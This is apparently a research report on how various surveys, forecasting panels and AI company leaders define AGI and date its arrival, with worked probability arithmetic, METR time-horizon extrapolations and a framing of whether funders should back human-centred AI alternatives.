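# AGI timelines and the case for investing in human-centred alternatives

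## What do "AGI" and "human-centred alternative" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Nobody knows when it will arrive. Forecasts, which people in the field call timelines, range from 2027 to the second half of the century.

AGI timelines matter to anyone funding technology that takes years to build, including AI designed to work with people instead of replacing them. Such AI might read a scan but leave the diagnosis to the doctor, or help thousands of citizens settle a policy dispute. Some people argue that even a modest chance of AGI within a few years is reason enough to fund these systems now. The same chance can also be a reason not to fund them, since an early AGI might overtake them before they are finished. Which argument is stronger depends largely on what "AGI" and "human-centred" mean, and neither term has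 a settled definition.

### One name, several thresholds

In September 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, more or less agreed. AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition or named a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's scores don't settle whether it is AGI. The model got 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 57.9% on a set of command-line computing tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, it got 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

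Forecasters can't leave things there, because a forecast needs an event to be about. Four definitions lie behind many of the best-known dates.

The oldest definition comes from surveys of machine-learning researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which includes physical work such as plumbing. The research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same question in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). For part of the sample in a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a looser definition, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

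The AI Impacts surveys also include a stricter milestone than HLMI, full automation of labour, which requires that machines could take over every occupation completely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The gap is puzzling because occupations are made up of tasks, and if machines do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation is left over. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, treats full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a lag, except that the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. More probably, people picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation". AI Impacts' *How should we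 analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers to both questions into a single forecast.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on a public forecasting site, swaps "every task" for four exams. A single unified system must:

- get through a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to unmask it,
- answer questions well across many fields of expertise,
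- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and
- given a suitable robot body, assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

The model car is the only requirement that involves robotics, and an AI could run a bank and still fail it. Metaculus also has an easier question without the robotics, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), so "the Metaculus date for AGI" can mean the forecast for either question.

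The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters with strong records. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

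The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has mostly stopped using the term "AGI". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead sets out a series of milestones. In the plain wording the group adopted in August 2026, an Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is what the group means when it does write "AGI", equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The formal test for TED-AI is whether it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs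 in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

Suppose a company starts selling an AI system that has no robot body. In every desk job, it beats nine out of ten professionals on 92% of the tasks, at twice the cost of a person. It writes all the company's software, but it is so poor at deciding which experiments to run next that the company would rather keep its researchers than rely on the system alone.

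| Threshold | What AI must do | Physical work? | Cost condition | The imagined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people | Fails |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, completely | Yes | Cheaper than people | Fails |
| Metaculus general AI | Conversation, knowledge, programming and robotics exams | Yes, one assembly job | None | Fails |
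| LEAP's AGI | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of desk tasks | No | At most five times human cost | Passes |
| Automated Coder | Replace a leading AI company's coders | No | A set share of the company's computing power | Passes |
| SAR | Replace its researchers too | No | A set share of the company's computing power | Fails |
| TED-AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | A cap on computing power | Fails |

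The TED-AI row is less obvious than the others because LEAP counts tasks and the AI Futures Project counts whole jobs. A system that does 92% of the tasks in every job might fully automate almost no jobs, since each would still have 8% of its tasks left. Those remaining tasks may also include the most important ones, such as choosing which experiments to run in research.

None of these definitions compares AI alone with a person using the same AI. HLMI compares unaided machines with human workers, and SAR compares AI with people who are explicitly denied access to it. A company could therefore pass the SAR milestone even if a team of people and AI still outperformed either alone. Whether such teams do outperform is an empirical question that the definitions don't settle.

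Even if people agreed on a definition of AGI, they would still disagree about when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### How to read a date

AGI forecasters usually give a probability for each year, and a forecast of "2050" is the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The lower and upper quartiles are the years by which the probability reaches 25% and 75%.

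LEAP's figures from April and May 2026 make a good exercise. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Supposing that this happens, the expert's quartiles and median were 2039, 2050 and 2065. "2050" makes the headline, but it is a conditional date, and to get the plain probability one has to multiply by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
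- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

Another 20% falls between 2065 and 2100, and the last 20% is the chance that the panel never agrees this century. On these numbers the unconditional median is not 2050 at all but somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough. Each figure is a median across many experts, and medians of separate answers don't have to multiply neatly.)

The same numbers include a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. If that chance is spread evenly over the years from the survey onwards, about 13 percentage points of it fall before 2035. If the yearly chance instead starts at zero and climbs steadily, about 8 points do. So someone who answers "2050" can consistently believe there is roughly a one-in-ten chance of AGI before 2035. For a funder whose project would take eight years, that earlier chance is more informative than the median.

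Distributions of this sort also tend to be lopsided, because AGI can't arrive in the past but can be delayed indefinitely. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10th percentile for automated coding at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The 10th percentile is five years before the median, while the 90th is more than fifty years after it. Lifland has since moved to earlier dates, but the shape is typical.

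How a question is asked also changes the answer. AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely HLMI was by certain years, and asked others for the year by which its probability would reach certain levels. The two versions produced different curves, although they should produce the same one. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. A group median also hides how much respondents disagree, so AI Impacts recommends showing the range of individual responses beside it.

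AGI forecasts also depend on conditions. The survey researchers assumed that science would continue without major disruption. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments paused AI development next spring and AGI came ten years later than forecast, the forecast would not have been wrong, but anyone who had read it as an unconditional prediction would have been badly misled.

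### Who does the work, and who decides

A human-centred alternative is an AI system or an institution designed so that people keep doing or deciding a substantial part of the work. This differs from everyday design talk, where "human-centred" tends to mean that a product is pleasant to use. A clumsy form that an accountant has to check and sign is human-centred in the sense used here, while a pleasant chatbot that files a tax return without showing it to anyone is not.

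"Substantial" is vague, so a scale helps. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels, according to how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls. At the first level, the program only displays what the model produces. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer laid down. At the third, it picks a tool and decides what to feed into it. At the fourth, it runs through many steps on its own and decides when to stop, but still uses tools that people supplied. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and control passes to the system. The paper calls systems that retain some human control "semi-autonomous".

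This scale measures control over the program, which is not quite the same as control over the result. Mitchell and colleagues' table would put a coding agent that writes and runs its own code at the top level, even if an engineer must read every change before it reaches customers and decides what takes effect. Without the engineer, the agent could receive a bug report, write a repair and put it into service on its own. It would then be fully autonomous in the sense that matters for funding, because it would plan and carry out a task without human contribution or approval along the way. The model may be identical in both cases, with only the arrangement around it changed, so a funder can pay for human-centred AI without training a new model.

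In engineering, the human-centred alternative is a human-in-the-loop system, in which a person must contribute to the result, approve it or be able to correct it before it takes effect. *Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an AI that processes a patient's CT scans and predicts whether there is disease, while a physician weighs the prediction and decides. The paper calls this "AI in the loop of human intelligence" and reserves "human in the loop" for people who label data or correct a model during training. Most current discussion uses "human in the loop" more broadly. Under either usage, a person's presence doesn't show how much they contribute, since even a physician with five seconds per scan is formally in the loop.

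Tool AI is capable AI kept limited in autonomy, generality or both, so that people direct its use. The standard example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but does nothing else. A biologist decides which protein to look at and what to do with the answer. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) rated several systems for a set of traits they consider dangerous in themselves, such as agent-like behaviour and long-range planning, and gave AlphaFold "none/low". Tesla's driving software got the same rating because its domain is narrow and its planning horizon is short, even though a car that steers itself has plenty of autonomy from moment to moment. A designer can therefore limit autonomy and generality separately.

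Collective intelligence is the ability of a group of people, with or without AI, to solve problems or make decisions better than its members could alone. Matteucci and colleagues point to Wikipedia and to Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy. The Taiwanese case shows how AI can help. Participants in an online consultation vote on one another's short statements, and software groups people by their voting patterns and picks out statements that win support across the groups. This shows participants and officials where people agree and disagree, but officials still have to negotiate the policy because the software doesn't choose it.

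These types overlap. A citizens' assembly that consulted a narrow forecasting tool and then required a human vote would belong to all three. "Human-centred alternative" is best kept separate from "hybrid intelligence", which Dellermann and colleagues define as people and AI together "reaching superior results to those each of them could have accomplished separately". Their definition requires better results, whereas a human-centred alternative may perform better or worse than AI alone.

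### The funding question

Sarma and colleagues remark that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change anything. Two people can accept the same timeline and spend their money differently because they have different aims and alternatives. Whether the prospect of AGI makes human-centred AI worth funding therefore depends on whose money it is and what else it could fund.

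In this report, "investing" means grants and contracts from private foundations and public research agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation, for researching, building and field-testing human-centred alternatives, including the institutions around the software. Companies spend far more on AI, but their ordinary product development is included only as a comparison, because a grant adds little if a firm would build the same thing anyway.

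The money would otherwise go to its next-best use. For a foundation worried about AGI, that might be research on making autonomous systems safe, or work on laws and treaties. The foundation might also save the money until AGI timelines are clearer.

The decision is about grants made in the next year or two, but what matters is when their results will be ready. The time between the grant and its results is the lead time. A project funded at the start of 2027 with a lead time of five years delivers at the start of 2032, so the relevant forecast is the probability of AGI before then, using a definition under which AGI would make the project useless or more valuable. For example, the Automated Coder might make a tool for coders useless, while a procedure by which citizens decide what they want from AI might be needed most after TED-AI. The question is therefore whether a foundation or public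 agency should, within the next year or two, move money from its next-best use into human-centred alternatives, given the chance that AGI arrives before they are ready and the chance that they remain useful afterwards.

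## When do researchers, forecasters and company leaders expect AGI?

A foundation can find a published forecast for almost any probability of AGI before 2032. In the spring of 2026, a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050. In November, a small group of specialist forecasters estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at nearly all mental work before 2028. Several company leaders expect AGI within about three years, and two of them have said it is already here. Different definitions explain part of this spread, but much of it is plain disagreement.

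### What AI researchers have answered since 2016

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, which has asked machine-learning researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. Its main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, the combined forecast of 352 researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. In 2022, 738 researchers gave it a 50% chance by 2059, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).

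The expected wait had dropped from 45 years to 37, but the predicted date had moved only two years earlier. The other six years of the drop were time that had passed between the two forecasts.

In the next survey, in October 2023, 2,778 researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. But some of the shift could also come from asking different people, because AI Impacts recruited respondents from two conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023.

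Thirteen years before 2060 is 2047, but the 2022 post gave 2059, not 2060. The one-year difference probably comes from how the answers were processed. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. An analyst then fits a smooth curve to each person's points and combines the curves into one, and AI Impacts acknowledges that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%, and an analyst could defend either as the group's view. A one-year difference between two write-ups is therefore not a concern, but the same choices can move a date by much more.

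The 2023 respondents also brought forward most of the narrower milestones. They expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel by about 2030. AI Impacts reported that they expected machines to be able to take over the job of AI researcher completely 25 years sooner than the 2022 respondents had, nearly twice the shift in HLMI. This milestone is also much more similar than HLMI to the one that the AI Futures Project now forecasts for 2027.

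The 2023 respondents gave full automation of labour, the survey's other broad milestone, a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116; the 2022 survey's median was 2164. The gap between the median dates for the two milestones shrank from about 104 years to 69. In 2022, AI Impacts left the full-automation answers out of its headline forecast and admitted that this biased the result. Including them would have made the forecast date later.

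AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The announcement's title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that the expected dates have moved earlier again, but the announcement doesn't give the number of years. The results show what researchers believed almost two years ago, before the releases that led Brockman and Huang to talk about AGI in the present tense.

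### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its standing panel, for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Panellists then gave the year in which they would expect this agreement, if it happens. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all desk work.

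The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, assuming it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. These forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a proven record on mostly near-term political and economic questions, also gave an 80% chance this century, but with a conditional median of 2047, which implies a 40% chance by that year.

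These products are only approximate and could be far off. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI arriving this century at 50%, 80% and 95%. If it does arrive this century, they put the chance of it arriving by 2050 at 50%, 30% and 90%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' unconditional chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 24% and 86%, with a median of 25%. The error is probably smaller with a larger panel, but measuring it would require the individual answers.

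Some critics object to any question that asks people to predict what a panel will say. For an earlier question, LEAP's members estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events had most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as if it were the probability of the scenario. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute has since corrected the wording, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The two quantities differ because a panellist who thinks the scenario has no chance may still answer 23%, expecting that share of colleagues to read the evidence differently.

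The AGI question mostly avoids this problem because it asks for the probability of a single event, which is a vote. A majority might not vote yes until years after a system had met every criterion, or might vote yes too soon because of an impressive demonstration. By 2065, many of today's panellists will have retired or died, so anyone answering has to guess how their successors will judge. But the vote gives the institute a question that will eventually have a definite answer, unlike the argument over GPT-6 Astra.

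A footnote in the institute's write-up could mislead anyone quoting the 2050 date. It describes the event as a commercial system beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, but the date is for the lower standard used in the question, the 90th percentile.

Other answers from the same survey suggest that the panel expects a lot to happen before AGI. Experts gave an average probability of 35% that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture has, well above their roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians. The median expert also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks four times out of five by 2030, roughly two decades before the panel expects AGI.

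### The AI Futures Project's changes of mind

The AI Futures Project sees no such gap, although its forecast dates have been less steady. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's median forecast for automated coding was mid-2032. In January 2026 the group moved its dates later, in April it moved them earlier, and in August it hardly changed them.

In February, the group also checked its scenario *AI 2027* against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best people) during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected it later than that, before counting any help from AI itself, because computing power and research staff would grow more slowly. In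 July, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

By August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave even odds that AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers (Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR) would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues said they all now expected SAR in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work (Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

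The biggest reason was a report by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

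Forecasters should change their forecasts a lot when they see evidence they had thought so unlikely, so the jump isn't a sign of carelessness. But the August forecast was badly wrong about the present, let alone the future. The November forecast relies heavily on one report, and METR itself would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

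The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the same post argues for a pause or at least a much slower pace. A funder who thinks a slowdown is likely should use later dates than the post gives.

### Two to three years, or already here

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to an October report (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the date kept getting closer. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, with an error of no more than a year (澎湃新闻 [The Paper], *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026).

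Hassabis's October estimate differs less from his earlier one than it seems to. The earlier estimate was three to five years, give or take a year, which runs from mid-2028 to mid-2032 if counted from June 2026. The new estimate is two to three years, which runs from late 2028 to late 2029 if counted from October. This falls entirely within the earlier range but drops the years after 2029.

Hassabis reached this forecast without lowering his standard for AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He has proposed a demanding test for it, which 程 (2026) describes in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. An AI would get only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 and have to work out Einstein's 1905 discoveries unaided.

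程 also collected other leaders' predictions. Elon Musk has repeatedly predicted that AI will surpass the smartest people in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the turning point in the same two years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said in September that it might take another five to ten years, but he was talking about superintelligence, so his estimate doesn't contradict theirs.

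When a podcast host asked Huang how many years away AGI was, he said he thought it had already arrived, but added that there was still zero chance of thousands of AI agents building a company like NVIDIA. These claims are hard to reconcile if AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, since people built NVIDIA.

Brockman was vaguer at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had built AGI. According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Franzen (2026) pointed out in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI's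 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman did not assess Astra against that definition.

Investors and analysts can use the term "AGI" just as loosely. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, uses the phrase "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

In July, 1,171 people who work at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies think they "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing that research down. They chose to sign, so they aren't a representative sample of their colleagues, and the statement gives no date. But their claim is about something near SAR, so it is easier to compare with the AI Futures Project's forecast than most executives' remarks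 about AGI are.

None of these leaders attaches a probability to their dates. "Two to three years" could mean a 50% chance or a 90% chance of AGI by then, and a funder can't calculate much without knowing which.

### Why the forecasts are decades apart

The table gives the main forecasts in the order in which people made them. LEAP's figures are the approximate unconditional ones.

| Whose forecast | When they answered | What they were forecasting | Date |
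|---|---|---|---|
| 352 AI researchers | 2016 | HLMI | 50% by 2061 |
| 738 AI researchers | 2022 | HLMI | 50% by 2059 or 2060 |
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |
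| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 40% by 2047 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029, no probability |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

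In the 2023 survey, the forecasts for HLMI and full automation were 69 years apart. Because both come from the same survey, differences in participants, incentives or date can't explain the gap, so it must come from the questions. It is also far larger than the ten to fifteen years that Sarma and colleagues attribute to framing when the definition stays the same. However respondents interpreted "task" and "occupation", the 2047 forecast for HLMI does not represent a settled opinion among AI researchers.

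Differences in definition explain less of the variation between forecasts than they seem to. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave later dates for AGI than AI researchers had given for HLMI in 2023, even though HLMI includes all physical work and LEAP's AGI needs no body, so in that respect AGI should arrive first. LEAP's requirement that a majority of the panel agree may add a few years. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may give more weight to the obstacles to turning a capable model into a system that works in every profession.

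Differences in definition are even less able to explain the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. TED-AI has to match the very best specialists, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. But LEAP requires a commercial product at a limited price, so a TED-AI that a company kept for its own research would not meet LEAP's definition. That could account for a delay of months or a few years, but not for the difference between a 35% to 65% chance before 2028 and a 20% chance by 2039. The forecasters disagree mainly about how much AI will speed up its own development.

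The definition of AGI matters more obviously on Metaculus, the public forecasting site, where one question requires an AI system to assemble a model car and another requires no robotics. Progress in software alone could resolve the second question and leave the first open for years. Users can also change their forecasts at any time, so a date quoted from the site should come with the day it was recorded.

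People who think AGI is near are more likely to join an AI company or spend their working lives forecasting it, so these groups would lean towards early dates even if every member were honest. AI Impacts has a broader sample, but its respondents are experts in building AI, not necessarily in forecasting it. Superforecasters have a forecasting record, but mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two.

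Saying that AGI is close helps company leaders raise money and sell products, and Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term. That is a good reason to ignore Brockman's "era", but a weaker reason to dismiss leaders' dates in general. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that over the previous 18 months company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters had been the furthest behind. Most of those predictions were about the near future, so leaders' accuracy on them doesn't show that they are right about AGI.

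The last difference is the date of the survey. Only the final three rows of the table come from the autumn of 2026. LEAP's experts answered before GPT-6 Astra and before METR's report on Anthropic, and the AI researchers' answers are older still. New surveys would probably give earlier dates, but LEAP's record suggests that experts don't change their minds quickly. The institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where each step up is a leap such as from electricity to agriculture. The experts' average rose by a fifth of a step, and the superforecasters' by two fifths. A new LEAP survey would not give a date anywhere near 2027 unless this autumn's news affected them far more than the previous year's did.

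For a project that delivers at the start of 2032, forecasts from LEAP's experts imply a roughly 3% to 8% chance that AGI arrives first. The lower figure assumes that the yearly chance rises steadily from zero, and the higher figure assumes that it stays constant until 2039. Forecasts from AI researchers surveyed in 2023 imply a chance of about 18% for HLMI and under 10% for full automation. The HLMI figure assumes a straight line between their 10% for 2027 and 50% for 2047. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI at least a 35% chance of arriving by the start of 2028, four years before the delivery date, if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

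## How are near dates derived from trends in AI capability?

Most forecasts of AGI within a few years begin with a trend. Companies have put more and more resources into their AI models, and the models have become more capable. Forecasters extend this trend until it reaches some threshold for AGI. Choosing what to measure and where to set the threshold is much harder than doing the arithmetic.

An older method based its forecasts on computing power alone. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation the human brain performs, how much it might take to train a model of comparable ability, and when somebody could afford that much. Cotra's median estimate was about 2050, revised two years later to about 2040. The method needed no evidence about what AI could do, which was an advantage when AI could do little. But it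 depended on guesses about the brain, and reasonable guesses differed by many factors of ten. Newer models of this kind project from hardware, investment and the size of training runs. Their central estimates were in the 2030s when Sarma and colleagues reviewed them in early 2026.

### What has been growing

Benjamin Todd's 2025 essay *The case for AGI by 2030* based its argument on several inputs to AI progress. Companies were training larger models, using reinforcement learning to teach them to reason, letting them compute for longer on each question, and adding software that lets them act as agents. They also had more computing power and more researchers, who kept finding better algorithms. Todd expected these inputs to keep growing until about 2028, and perhaps 2032, before money, chips, electricity and people ran short. If he is right, AGI will either arrive by about 2030 or take much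 longer, so the chance of it arriving in any given year is highest in the next few years.

The gains from more computing power and better algorithms multiply. If a company uses four times as much computing power, and its new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, the effect is the same as using twelve times as much computing power with the old algorithms. Forecasters call the combined quantity effective compute.

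All of Todd's drivers continue, but some look harder to sustain. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer, has improved models less suddenly than some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments that reinforcement learning would enable models to complete eight-hour software tasks by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month and managed tasks of a little over two hours. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump.

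The computing power used for reinforcement learning also can't grow faster than a company's total computing power indefinitely. A company that uses 2% of its computing power on reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold without buying many more chips, but a company that uses half can only double it. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task where it is harder to apply.

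Using more computation when a system runs still improves results, but it raises costs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers run up $23,000 a day in computing costs for their coding agents. Spending on that scale could put a very capable system over LEAP's cost limit for AGI. Agent software also still has a large effect on results, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows.

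Forecasters need a measure of what the models can do, because none of these inputs directly measures how close the models are to AGI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of these forecasts use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

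METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. The AI then tries each task six times. METR plots the AI's success against the human times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

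A technical note from METR (2026) gives the formula for any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours if *β* is 1, but only 1 hour if *β* is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ widely in the length of task they can complete reliably.

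An 80% horizon of three hours means that the curve predicts an 80% success rate across three-hour tasks, but the chance of success on a particular task may be higher or lower. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks, where forecasters need them most. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had actual human completion times for just five of those. Cotra, who now works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

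### From three hours to a work-year

The calculation assumes that the best 80% horizon in spring 2026 is 3.1 hours and that the target is a work-year of about 2,000 hours.

1. Divide the target by the starting point: 2,000 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 645, so the horizon has to grow 645-fold.
2. Turn this into doublings. Nine doublings give 512 and ten give 1,024, and the exact answer is 9.3.
3. Multiply by the doubling time. At one doubling every 4 months, 9.3 doublings take about 37 months, which gives mid-2029.

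The doubling time is disputed. Over the long run it was about 7 months, but ryan_greenblatt put it closer to 6 months in 2024 and 4.5 in 2025. The AI Futures Project used 5.5 months until *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lowered the estimate to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

The starting point has probably moved since spring too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites an unofficial estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September. The estimate is converted into METR's units from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. From there, a work-year is only 6.2 doublings away.

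| Doubling time | From 3.1 hours in spring 2026 | From 26.7 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2028 |
| 5.5 months | Mid-2030 | Mid-2029 |
| 7 months | Late 2031 | Spring 2030 |

The two starting points are hard to reconcile. Going from 3.1 to 26.7 hours in about five months would require a doubling every seven weeks, far faster than any estimate of the trend. Either models improved unusually quickly over the summer, or the conversion from benchmark scores gives too high a figure, or both.

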